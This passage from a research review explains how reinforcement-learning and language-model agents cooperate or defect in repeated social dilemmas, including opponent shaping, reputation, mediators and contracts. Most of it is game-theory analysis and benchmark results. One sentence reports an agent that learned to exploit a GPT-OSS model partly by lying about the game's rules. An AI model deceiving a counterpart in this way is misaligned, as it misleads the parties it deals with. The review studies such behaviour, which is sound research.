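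In the stag hunt, by contrast, the shaper helped both players. Nine out of ten pairs of ordinary learners settled on hare, while every pair with a shaper settled on stag. The altered prisoner's dilemma is weaker evidence of goodwill, because Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation until it was the shaper's best outcome. The experiment shows that a shaper that benefits most from mutual cooperation can bring it about with a partner whose payoffs still favor defection.

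In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) wanted to train agents that cooperate without being easily exploited. They first trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with ordinary reinforcement learning, with each model playing against itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models cooperated some of the time at first but stopped during training. This kind of learning can therefore remove cooperative habits that a language model acquired in earlier training.

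They then adapted a shaping method called Advantage Alignment, which takes little enough compute to use on large models. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent expected. The method reinforces actions that benefit the partner when the agent's own recent advantages are positive, and actions that hurt the partner when they are negative. The agent thus learns to reward good treatment and punish bad treatment. Training requires the partner's payoffs, but the trained agent can act without them.

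With the same payoffs as in the tournament, Qwen models with seven billion parameters averaged 2.96 per round with one another after this training, and exactly 1 when the researchers left out the shaping term. The models trained with the term cooperated with a partner that always cooperated, but against one that always defected, they lost the first round and then defected too. Backward induction would predict that cooperation breaks down into defection in these ten-round games, but it did not.

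Piche and colleagues also used a harder game, in which two agents exchange messages and then divide ten coins that are worth more to one of them than to the other. Agents trained to maximise the joint payoff earned 49.9 each per round when playing each other, but only 17.5 against greedy agents, which earned 50.6. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned 41.6 each when playing each other, and 26.2 against greedy agents, which earned 30.0.

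The most demanding test was to train a new agent to beat a fixed one. An agent trained against GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model running with little reasoning, learned to exploit it, partly by lying about the rules. An agent trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate, because no other strategy earned a higher payoff.

The training doesn't always work. In the coin game, two of eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with a different model family, Olmo, broke down into malformed text. Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce the original small-network version of Advantage Alignment in any of six attempts, though they had to rebuild it because the code for that experiment isn't public.

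### Nothing to influence

All these agents cooperate because their partner's behaviour or learning responds to what they do. A cautious agent acts for quite different reasons. A maximin player that considers the worst case afresh before each round always defects, whatever happened in earlier rounds. When the partner is such a player, its learning step in LOLA's formula is zero, so the added term vanishes and the rest of the formula favours defection. Such a player also breaks the second link in Weis and colleagues' chain, because nobody can extort cooperation from an agent that never adapts.

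This is an inference, since none of these studies trained a shaper against an agent that plans for the worst case. Piche and colleagues came closest. They paired their agents with a partner that always defected, as a worst-case planner would in this game, and their agents stopped cooperating with it after one round.

Being open to influence can also lower an agent's payoff. The ordinary learner that met DUOS averaged 0.90, and the language model that met a shaper got 0.10. Both could have guaranteed themselves 1 by always defecting. A loss limit like M-Qubed's might be a compromise, because it leaves an agent open to influence only until its losses reach the limit.

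## Language models facing the same partner over many rounds

The agents in the last few sections learned each game by playing it many times. A manufacturer could skip this training and use an ordinary language model such as GPT-5.2 or Claude. In most of the experiments below, a prompt sets out the payoffs, lists the moves so far and asks for the next one. The model's weights stay fixed, so it can learn about its partner only from that list. Its play also reflects habits from its earlier training, which probably included a good deal of writing about the prisoner's dilemma.

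### GPT-4 and a partner that defects once

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had five models play ten-round games against each other and against a few simple programs. The models were GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2, all long superseded. The prompt included the number of rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player scored 8 if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 10 and the cooperator 0.

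One of the programs defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round, then defected in the other nine. It finished with 90 points and the program with 10. If GPT-4 had kept cooperating, it would have had 72 and the program 82. But GPT-4 cooperated in every round with a program that never defected, and also with a copy of itself, so it behaved much like a grim-trigger player.

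The wording of the prompt doesn't seem to explain GPT-4's unforgiving play. When Akata and colleagues reordered and renamed the options and replaced points with dollars or coins, GPT-4 still hardly ever returned to cooperation after a defection, except in two versions with coins. When they told it in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds, evidently using the pattern to earn 95 points, the maximum against this partner. It became more forgiving when they told it that the other player can make mistakes.

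GPT-4 did worse in Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game in which M-Qubed also did poorly. People often solve it by taking turns, but GPT-4 kept choosing its preferred option against a program that alternated, so the two coordinated in only half the rounds. GPT-4 coordinated better when it was prompted to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, used longer games and a wider range of partners. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played 100-round games against programs that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, from 0 to 100%. The researchers repeated each game 100 times. They also quizzed the models on the rules and the history of play, and the models answered most questions with 80–100% accuracy.

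Against a partner that moved at random, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 forgave easily and seldom retaliated as long as the partner defected in fewer than 30% of rounds. Llama 3 mostly defected unless the partner always cooperated. Llama 3's strategy scored higher because the partner's moves didn't depend on the model's, which made defecting the best reply in every round. The experiment therefore measures how tolerant the models were, but not whether they could keep a responsive partner cooperating.

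### Newer models disagree about the last round

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the newest broad comparison, covering 25 models from seven developers. The models played 38 games against each other and against fixed strategies. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The models also differed in how they played when they knew which round was last. Backward induction implies that players should defect in all ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, but people typically still cooperate 10–20% of the time in the last one. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always in the first round and 57% of the time in the last. Gemini 3 Pro started at 87%, stayed above 54% through round nine and dropped to zero in the last. GPT-5 Nano stayed below 3% throughout. Gemini's pattern is close to what theory predicts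 for a self-interested player who thinks its partner might reward cooperation. Claude's is harder to explain this way. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but notes that it may just not be applying backward induction.

Cooperation also changed between generations, rising from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash but falling from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini and 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano. The fall at OpenAI partly reflects model size, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Defection less than doubled between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, from about 50% to 94%, so Affonso is mistaken in warning that a company making this upgrade would get a model that defects 33 times more often.

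These averages don't show how strongly some models respond to their partner. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. They also cooperated more with partners that had a good reputation (62%) than with those that had a bad one (42%), but the partner's actual strategy mattered more as the game went on. If the extortionate partners played as Press and Dyson describe, the models lowered their own scores by cooperating so rarely with them.

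### Changing the chance of another round

The benchmark *CoopEval* (2026) compares several mechanisms for sustaining cooperation, including repetition. How well repetition works should depend on how likely another round is. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied this likelihood by ending their prisoner's dilemma after each round with a probability of 10%, 25% or 75%, which the prompt stated. These probabilities correspond to discount factors (δ) of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25. With their payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if δ is at least 1/2, which is true in the first two conditions but not in the third.

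Each tournament began with two copies each of two language models and ten standard strategies such as tit-for-tat, making 24 players in total. Over five phases, the strategies that scored well multiplied and the others dwindled. The older pair of models was Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the newer pair was Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. The table shows how often the models cooperated.

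| Models | Chance of ending | δ | Gemini | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Older** | 10% | 0.90 | 63% | 81% |
| **Older** | 25% | 0.75 | 47% | 80% |
| **Newer** | 10% | 0.90 | 85% | 88% |
| **Newer** | 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| **Newer** | 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Both Gemini models cooperated less as future rounds became less important, and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost stopped cooperating in the tournament where most games lasted a single round. It grew from 2 copies to 16 in that tournament, while GPT-4o mini died out by the third phase.

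GPT-4o mini cooperated more in shorter matches, where cooperation made least sense, probably because it ignored the short horizon. It usually opens by cooperating and defects after a partner has defected against it. In a long match this retaliation lowers its average cooperation rate, while a match of one or two rounds gives it little chance to retaliate. Payne and Alloui-Cros say instead that it became nicer as the future shrank, but it forgave a defecting partner at about the same rate in all three conditions, between 15% and 19% of the time, although the figure for the shortest games rests on only six cases.

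The researchers ran each tournament only once, and the mix of partners changed from phase to phase, so small differences in the table may not mean much. Cooperation rates clearly depended on the partners. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku all cooperated more than 92% of the time in a tournament where the only other players were a random player and one that tried to infer its partner's strategy.

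The models were prompted to explain their reasoning before each move, which produced nearly 32,000 short explanations. Two language models coded a tenth of them for whether they mentioned how long the game might last and whether they contained a hypothesis about the partner. Gemini mentioned the game's length more often than OpenAI's models in every condition. In the shortest games, it did so in 146 of the 148 explanations on which the coders agreed, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-4o mini.

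One of Gemini's rare cooperative moves in the shortest games followed an arithmetic error. It calculated that the match would last four rounds on average, rather than 1.33, and concluded that building trust was worthwhile. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as a sign that the model's explanations influence its moves, which is plausible because it writes the explanation first. The broader correlations between explanations and moves are weaker evidence, because a model that had already settled on a move could write an explanation to fit it.

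### The same instructions in a different format

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests how far such results depend on the prompt. The researchers ran ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, with 30 runs per condition, in which DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 each played against a copy of itself. The prompt described the model as a strategic participant who wants the highest long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. The researchers wrote this persona as prose, as a bulleted list and as a table, and also varied how they described the game and displayed past moves.

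The table gives the resulting changes in cooperation, in percentage points. The last row shows the largest difference between any two ways of displaying the history.

| Change in the prompt | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Persona: prose to list** | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| **Persona: prose to table** | −1.2 | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
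| **Game: standard to moral wording** | +19.3 | +0.8 | −9.0 | +2.2 |
| **Game: standard to risk wording** | +4.7 | +3.3 | −7.5 | −6.7 |
| **History: largest difference** | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when the persona was written in prose and 23.0% of the time when it was a list. At 98.2%, it must have cooperated in more than four out of five last rounds, despite its instructions to look for an advantage. The list gives "Stay strategic and competitive" its own line, while the prose mentions staying competitive only in passing. But this difference in wording can't be the whole explanation, because the table contains the same phrase as the list, and GPT-5.2 cooperated about 97% of the time with the table.

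The list usually had a larger effect when a model played against a copy of itself. It changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points against a copy, but by an average of 27 against four fixed programs. This is probably because a copy retaliates and some of the programs don't, so a few extra early defections can reduce cooperation for the rest of the game. DeepSeek's cooperation, however, changed by about 10 points against the programs and only 1 against a copy.

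*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, an earlier paper by the same team (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), reports another odd result. Against a program that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 earned 2 points more per round with the table than with the prose. A gap that large is only possible if GPT-5.2 cooperated in every round with the prose and defected in every round, including the first, with the table. Yet with the same table, it nearly always cooperated with its copy. The partner's behaviour can't have affected the first move, so some other difference between the two set-ups probably explains the result.

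For a developer, the layout of a prompt may therefore matter as much as the choice of model. Two versions of GPT-5.2's persona differed by 75 points, more than the 70 points between the most and least cooperative of Affonso's 25 models. A different prompt might well produce a different ranking of those models. Payne and Alloui-Cros made their comparison fair by giving every model an identical prompt, but this leaves open whether Gemini would still be the more ruthless model with other instructions. The finding about GPT-4's grudge is better supported because Akata and colleagues varied the prompt themselves. Differences in how studies display past moves are a smaller worry, since they had the least effect on three of the four models.

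In their earlier paper, Ye and colleagues argue that claims about simulated societies should be no stronger than the robustness checks behind them, and that researchers should run those checks on several models. A researcher who tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that the choice between prose and a list hardly matters.

### Group averages that look human

A model can match people's average cooperation and still make its decisions differently. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated a large human experiment with language models in place of the participants. Each player occupied one point in a network and chose one move per round that applied to all its neighbours. One network had 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with between 2 and 16. The prompts used "green"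 and "brown" as names for the moves so that the models would be less likely to recognise the prisoner's dilemma.

Nine open-weight models cooperated at very different rates. The researchers chose Llama 4 for the main analysis because its average was closest to the human one, so some of the agreement is a result of selection. The agreement is also only approximate, since people cooperated more often than Llama 4 on both the regular network (37% versus 29%) and the uneven one (40% versus 31%). In both groups, cooperation fell early and then levelled off, and the shape of the network made little difference.

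Llama 4 matched people less well at the individual level. On the regular network, people varied more in how often they cooperated, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, compared with 7 for copies of Llama 4. On the uneven network the standard deviations were close, at 16 and 15. People were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had just done so, and the relationship was roughly linear. Llama 4's responses were often steeper. On the regular network, copies that had just defected even became less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours did.

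Replacing a fifth of the copies with players that moved at random brought the group's fluctuations closer to the human pattern on both fixed networks, but it did not correct the decision rule. A model with the wrong rule can match the human average under one set of conditions and still fail to predict how people would respond to a change in the game. When the researchers reshuffled everyone's neighbours after each round, people cooperated about 8 points less on both networks, while Llama 4 cooperated 5 points less on the regular network but 5 points more on the uneven one.

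### Do language models plan for the worst case?

A maximin player, which plans for the worst case, is never the first to cooperate and defects however likely another round is. Few of these models play this way. GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro usually cooperated in the first round, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation rate rose from 2% to 85% as δ, the probability of another round, increased from 0.25 to 0.9.

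GPT-5 Nano comes closest to playing like a maximin player, but it may not be defecting out of caution. In an example that Affonso prints, it defends defection as the dominant strategy, an argument that doesn't depend on fearing the worst outcome. Backward induction would also lead it to defect in every round. A stag hunt would test caution better, because neither argument applies there.

Affonso's other games offer some indirect evidence against general caution as the main cause of defection. Twenty of the 25 models scored very low on a measure of risk-taking, yet their cooperation rates varied widely. If caution were the main cause, those rates should have been much more alike. The network experiment also counts against worst-case reasoning. A player whose neighbour defected got nothing from that neighbour whichever move it chose, so the worst case was the same for both moves. A maximin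 player would have had no reason to prefer defection, yet Llama 4 defected about 70% of the time.

Models' choices also seem to depend on how likely the partner is to act as they do, which the maximin rule ignores. Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. When a model seemed to favour copies of itself, it was because it inferred that the copy's choices would be correlated with its own. It cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices were equally correlated.

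The models' stated reasons provide little direct evidence about caution. Payne and Alloui-Cros did not code the models' explanations for fear of exploitation. In a few of the explanations they quote, the models do call defection the safer choice or mention not being exploited, but the partner in those matches had already defected most of the time. The worst case was then also the most likely, so an agent maximising its expected payoff would have defected too.

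Experiments that prompt a model to be cautious are also scarce. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 20 personas in a 15-round version of the prisoner's dilemma. The partner was GPT-4.1 mini, and the players exchanged a message before each move. The personas included an anxious woman who fears deception, a man who distrusts smooth talk and a mother who chooses safety over risk. Both players cooperated in about 74% of rounds, and two of the four models cooperated throughout most of their games.

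Leon and colleagues sorted the personas into five groups. The mother belonged to one of the two groups that cooperated most consistently. A risk-loving man was one of two personas in the group most likely to exploit the partner. This hints that a model may not take "safety" to mean defection, but the groups mix many traits, and each persona played only a few games.

The risk wording that Ye and colleagues tested changed cooperation by less than 8 points in every model. This doesn't settle the matter either, because the wording describes cooperation as safer than defection, and a maximin player would rank them the other way around. Telling an agent to avoid the worst possible outcome would be quite a different instruction.

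## Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts compared

The manufacturer can choose its own agent's model and prompt, but not the supplier's. The two firms may still be able to agree on rules for how their agents deal with each other. Emanuel Tewolde, Xiao Zhang and colleagues built *CoopEval* to compare four kinds of rules: repeated play with one partner, reputation, mediators and contracts. All four are meant to make cooperation the better choice even for a selfish agent.

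### How each mechanism works

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. Every prompt told the model to maximise its own points. The models played four games:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs are the ones used here.
- **Traveler's dilemma.** The players name numbers from 2 to 5, with a bonus of 2 for the lower number.
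- **Trust game.** One player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if they cooperate and 4 if neither does, but an investor whose partner keeps everything gets 0 while the partner gets 20.
- **Public goods game.** Each of three players can put a point into a common pot, which grows by half and is then split equally. A contributor gets back only half a point of its own contribution.

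With repetition, another round against the same partner follows with probability δ = 0.8, and each player sees the last three rounds. With reputation, δ is the same but the partner changes every round, and each player sees its new partner's recent record.

A mediator is a third party to which players can hand over their move. It publishes its rule in advance, counts how many players have delegated, and plays the same action for all of them. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good rule is to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does. These are a player's own payoffs under that rule:

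| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Delegate** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating never pays less than defecting, and it pays 1 more when the other player delegates too.

A contract attaches a payment between the players to each action, and takes effect only if everyone signs. Suppose a player that cooperates receives 2 points from the other player. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out. A player that cheats a cooperator gets 3 and hands over 2. The player's own payoffs become:

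| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 2 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 1 |

The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each model proposed one, then all the models voted and played under the winning proposal.

Theorem 1 of *CoopEval* gives a reason to test all four mechanisms. If some combination of actions would give every player more than a Nash equilibrium of the base game does, then each mechanism has a subgame-perfect equilibrium that delivers those higher payoffs. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough δ, and reputation requires a detailed record. The proof for each mechanism uses a form of grim trigger. With a mediator, for example, everyone proposes the rule that yields the higher payoffs, delegates if that rule wins, and otherwise plays the original equilibrium.

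For records that go back only a few rounds, as in the experiments, the researchers prove the weaker result that the cooperative outcome is a Nash equilibrium, though the threats behind it may not be credible. The experiments' settings still easily support cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that cheats gains 1 and can expect to lose 1 in each of the next three rounds, a loss worth 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95. As with the folk theorem, there are also bad equilibria, including everyone defecting, which is an equilibrium under every mechanism.

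### What the models did

In single rounds without a mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, though less in the public goods game. The table shows the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved, where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The extended record also shows how a partner's earlier partners had behaved.

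| | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game | Traveler's dilemma | Public goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single round** | 10% | 9% | 6% | 3% | 7% |
| **Repetition** | 77% | 89% | 36% | 33% | 59% |
| **Reputation, plain record** | 41% | 67% | 4% | 17% | 32% |
| **Reputation, extended record** | 36% | 43% | 2% | 10% | 23% |
| **Mediator** | 83% | 81% | 67% | 47% | 69% |
| **Contract** | 84% | 78% | 71% | 88% | 80% |

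In the prisoner's dilemma, these figures are also the share of cooperative moves, because each cooperative move adds one point to the players' total. Changing partners every round therefore cut cooperation from 77% to 41% or less. In the traveler's dilemma, reputation did no better than no mechanism.

Contracts performed best on average, mostly because of their results in the public goods game. In the trust game, plain repetition did best. In the repeated public goods game, a player can punish a free-rider only by withholding its own contribution, which also hurts the third player. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of that game.

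Repetition worked about equally well at every δ tested. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was 86% at δ = 0.7, 77% at 0.8 and 84% at 0.9. These similar rates don't mean that the models ignore the future, because all three values are high enough to make cooperation attractive even to a player with only moderate trust in its partner. They are also well above 0.25, the value at which Gemini 2.5 Flash almost stopped cooperating in Payne and Alloui-Cros's study.

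Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned more. Without a mechanism, most of the little cooperation disappeared, and the average gain fell from 7% to 2%. With repetition, the gain rose from 59% to 99%, and with mediators and contracts it rose to almost 100%. They could not do the calculation for reputation, because a model's payoff there doesn't come from a fixed pairing.

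The models don't change in this simulation. Selection mostly removes the ones that handle a mechanism badly, such as GPT-4o, which sometimes identified delegating as its best option but still randomised to "stay unpredictable". Qwen's results with contracts in the public goods game show how much a model's payoff depends on its partners. Qwen earned the second-highest payoff in the mixed population but the second-lowest by the end of selection, presumably because it had been profiting from partners that selection removed.

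Selection can also work against cooperation, because copying the highest earners spreads cooperation only where the rules already reward it. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates users who copy the set-ups of higher-earning peers in three group dilemmas, with strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Large groups ended up mostly selfish in all three games. In groups of four, competition between groups partly restored cooperation in two of the games.

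### Why a past defection may be a good sign

Reputation did worst in *CoopEval*, perhaps partly because records are hard to interpret. Suppose the buyer's agent meets a supplier's agent that defected in its last round. A first-order record shows only the defection. A higher-order record also shows whom it defected on, which may have been a known cheat. In a market without courts, agents punish cheats by defecting on them, so an agent that does this should arguably keep its good reputation.

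A reputation system that tracks only an agent's last move can discourage agents from punishing defectors. Suppose every agent copies its new partner's last move, and the buyer's agent, which has a clean record, meets a supplier that always defects. If the buyer's agent cooperates, it gets 0 now and 2 in the next round. If it defects, it gets 1 now, but its next partner sees the defection and defects in turn. The buyer's agent then has to cooperate and accept 0 to restore its record. By punishing the supplier, it gains 1 point now and loses 2 in the next round, which leaves it 0.6 points worse off at δ = 0.8. A selfish agent would therefore cooperate with the supplier instead of punishing it.

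If the next partner can see from the record that the defection was justified, it still cooperates, and the agent keeps the extra point. The proof of Theorem 1 uses a rule of this kind, called standing, under which an agent loses its good standing only by failing to cooperate with a partner in good standing.

Agents that cooperate with everyone cause a subtler problem, because they reward even known cheats. While nobody cheats, they earn exactly as much as agents that punish cheats, so their share of the population can grow unnoticed. Suppose that share is u and the rest punish. A known cheat gets 3 points from each unconditional cooperator and 1 from each punisher, an average of 1 + 2u. Once u exceeds 1/2, a cheat earns more than the 2 points that honest agents get from one another. Theorists call the unconditional cooperators second-order free-riders, because they leave the burden of punishing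 to others.

### What the models made of the records

The models cooperated less with the extended record than with the plain one, even though the extended record should help with both problems. Most of the gap came from the trust game, and the gap in the prisoner's dilemma was small. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models struggle with long histories. The extended record is a tree of matches within matches, and a model might easily get lost in it. An AI judge classified 58% of the models' explanations under reputation as mentioning uncertainty about the other players' intentions, a far higher share than under any other mechanism.

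Two of the results look perverse at first. Models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. Against partners that had just defected, they defected 80–100% of the time, so they did read the record, but a good one earned no extra trust. Reputation also seemed to work better when the future mattered less. With the plain record, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was 54% at δ = 0.7, 41% at 0.8 and 32% at 0.9. (The extended record gave 47%, 36% and 41%, which is hardly a trend.)

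Timing may explain much of both. Partners without a history appear only in the first round. By the time a partner has a record, the model has already had some bad rounds and may be reacting to those. If cooperation fades over the rounds, the scoring alone would produce the odd effect of δ. The researchers always ran 15 rounds and used δ to give later ones less weight. The first three rounds carry about two-thirds of the weight at δ = 0.7 but only a third at 0.9, so the same behaviour would look more cooperative at 0.7.

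Reputation did work in a stag hunt, where mutual cooperation pays 5. The models averaged 4.96 with the plain record, compared with 4.79 with repetition, 4.71 with mediators and 4.33 with contracts. No player in a stag hunt gains by defecting against a cooperator, so a record only has to reassure players, not deter them from defecting.

### Which behaviour deserves a good name

Language models may increasingly be asked to decide what counts as good behaviour. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 short scenarios in which one person helps another or refuses to. The models judged whether the first person was good or bad, knowing the recipient's reputation.

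Nearly all of them agreed that helping a good person is good and refusing is bad, but they disagreed about how to judge helping or refusing someone with a bad reputation. Pires and colleagues then simulated a population whose members choose whether to help one another and imitate whoever does well. The table shows four rules for judging people who deal with someone bad, and how much cooperation each rule sustained when everyone agreed on each person's reputation.

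| Rule | Helping a bad person | Refusing a bad person | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stern judging** | Bad | Good | 96% |
| **Simple standing** | Good | Good | 75% |
| **Image scoring** | Good | Bad | 51% |
| **Shunning** | Bad | Bad | 24% |

Stern judging does best because it deals with both problems above. Players can punish a cheat without losing their good reputation, but they lose it if they help one. Shunning does worst because anyone who meets a bad player is judged bad too, whatever they do.

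Most of the models fell between image scoring and simple standing, with newer and larger ones generally closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came near stern judging, and its rule outperformed the others only when everyone agreed on each agent's reputation. When each member of the population kept private opinions, cooperation under Llama's rule fell almost to zero, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's cruder rule, close to image scoring, held up moderately well. If two observers disagree about whether an agent is a cheat, stern judging makes them disagree about everyone who deals with that agent too.

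When Pires and colleagues told models that the goal was to maximise cooperation, the models' judgements moved towards image scoring, which works well for private opinions but poorly for a shared ratings system. Nearly all the models also judged people somewhat differently depending on the gender and cultural background their names suggested.

### Donor games and gossip

Most research on reputation uses a simpler game, in which a donor decides whether to give up points so that a recipient gains more than the donor loses. If two players each decide whether to give up 1 point so that the other gains 2, the result is the prisoner's dilemma used here, apart from an extra point for each player.

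In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) used a donor game to study whether models can build up a norm of cooperation over generations. Twelve agents, all running the same model, each started with 10 units. In every round, a donor chose how much to give, and the recipient got double that amount. No two agents met twice, but a donor could see what the recipient had last given, what that recipient's partner had given before, and so on up to three steps back. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies.

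Over ten generations, agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous on average, Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little, and GPT-4o became stingier. These models are long out of date, but two details are still instructive. Only three of the five Claude runs succeeded, and in those the first generation gave away between 50% and 54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society starting below some threshold is bound to fail, much like the tipping point in Li and Lukyanov's model, though five runs are too few to establish this. A longer record of past donations also helped. When donors could see only one step back, cooperation grew less with Claude, and Gemini's modest gains disappeared. A longer record had the opposite effect in *CoopEval*, perhaps because its branching history is much harder to read than a single chain of three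 donations.

Donors could also punish a recipient by spending some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Claude agents hardly ever did this, yet they ended up richer with the option than without it. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and became poorer.

Selection may not have driven the change. In the best Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read. If Claude simply tends to make strategies more generous when it revises them, generosity would rise even if survival were random. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) responds to this objection by adding a neutral condition, without selection, to its own experiment.

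Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, replaced the record with gossip. Again no two agents met twice, and only the donor and the recipient saw what the donor did. The recipient could then publish a message about it to everyone, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. In theory, cooperation is an equilibrium if the game has no fixed end and δ is at least the cost divided by the benefit. Without gossip, defection is the only equilibrium, because a donor's later partners never learn what it did.

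The models' behavior mostly matched the theory. With δ at 0.99 and no gossip, six of the eight models never donated, and GPT-4o mini donated most often, at 36% of the time. With gossip, cooperation ranged from 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning. Reasoning models generally cooperated less when δ was lower, and hardly at all when the game had a known end. Some models without reasoning kept donating even then.

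Reputation worked far better here than in *CoopEval*. The designs differ in too many ways to identify a single cause, but a witness's verdict is probably easier for a model to use than a table of moves. Zhu and colleagues tested something close to this by reducing the messages to a 1 or a 0. Cooperation dropped sharply when the agents had not agreed on what the digits meant, and several models did worse even when the agents had agreed.

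Gossip can also be false. The researchers added two agents that always defected, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the two liars, because they could compare the rumours with their own experience.

### Choosing partners, and recognising them

So far, agents have been paired at random, but in a real market the manufacturer's agent can switch to another trading partner. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, trained 32 deep Q-learning agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.99.

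Son and colleagues first matched the agents at random with their neighbours in a network, and showed each agent only its opponent's last move. Densely connected networks nearly always ended in mutual defection. An agent with few neighbours keeps meeting the same ones, so it can learn that defecting brings retaliation, but an agent with many neighbours rarely plays its next game against the one it just cheated. They compare this to lowering δ. Defection also spread further in networks with short paths between agents, even when the number of neighbours stayed the same.

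They then let every agent pick its partner from the whole population. Mutual cooperation became common even though the network was as dense as possible, because cooperators could seek each other out and agents that chose a partner to exploit often met retaliation.

Cooperation took hold more slowly when agents could see a longer record. An agent that defects only in retaliation has some defections in its history, while one that cooperates with everybody has almost none. With five or ten past moves visible, exploiters could tell the two apart and target the unconditional cooperators. Cooperation took hold only after most of these victims had learned to retaliate, so this is another way in which unconditional cooperators help exploiters persist.

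Showing agents their opponent's identity number along with its last move did more harm, and mutual cooperation fell below 30%. An exploiter only has to learn to defect against the agent it has picked, while a popular cooperator is picked by many agents and must learn to retaliate against each exploiter separately. When agents saw the identity number with five or ten past moves, mutual cooperation was back above 50% and no longer clearly different from the runs without identities. The longer record presumably encouraged agents to respond to an opponent's conduct instead of its number, and a learned response to conduct carries over from one partner to the next.

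This finding is about how these networks learn, and it doesn't mean that markets should hide participants' identities. Each record still has to be tied to a particular participant, because a supplier that can escape its history by registering under a new name has no reputation to lose.

### What a cautious agent gets from each mechanism

For an agent that plans for the worst case, what a mechanism guarantees matters more than what usually happens under it. For each setting, the table gives a sensible cooperative strategy in the prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.8, along with that strategy's average payoff per round. Always defecting guarantees a payoff of 1 in every row.

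| Setting | Cooperative strategy | Payoff if others do the same | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single round** | Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| **Repetition** | Tit-for-tat | 2 | 0.8 |
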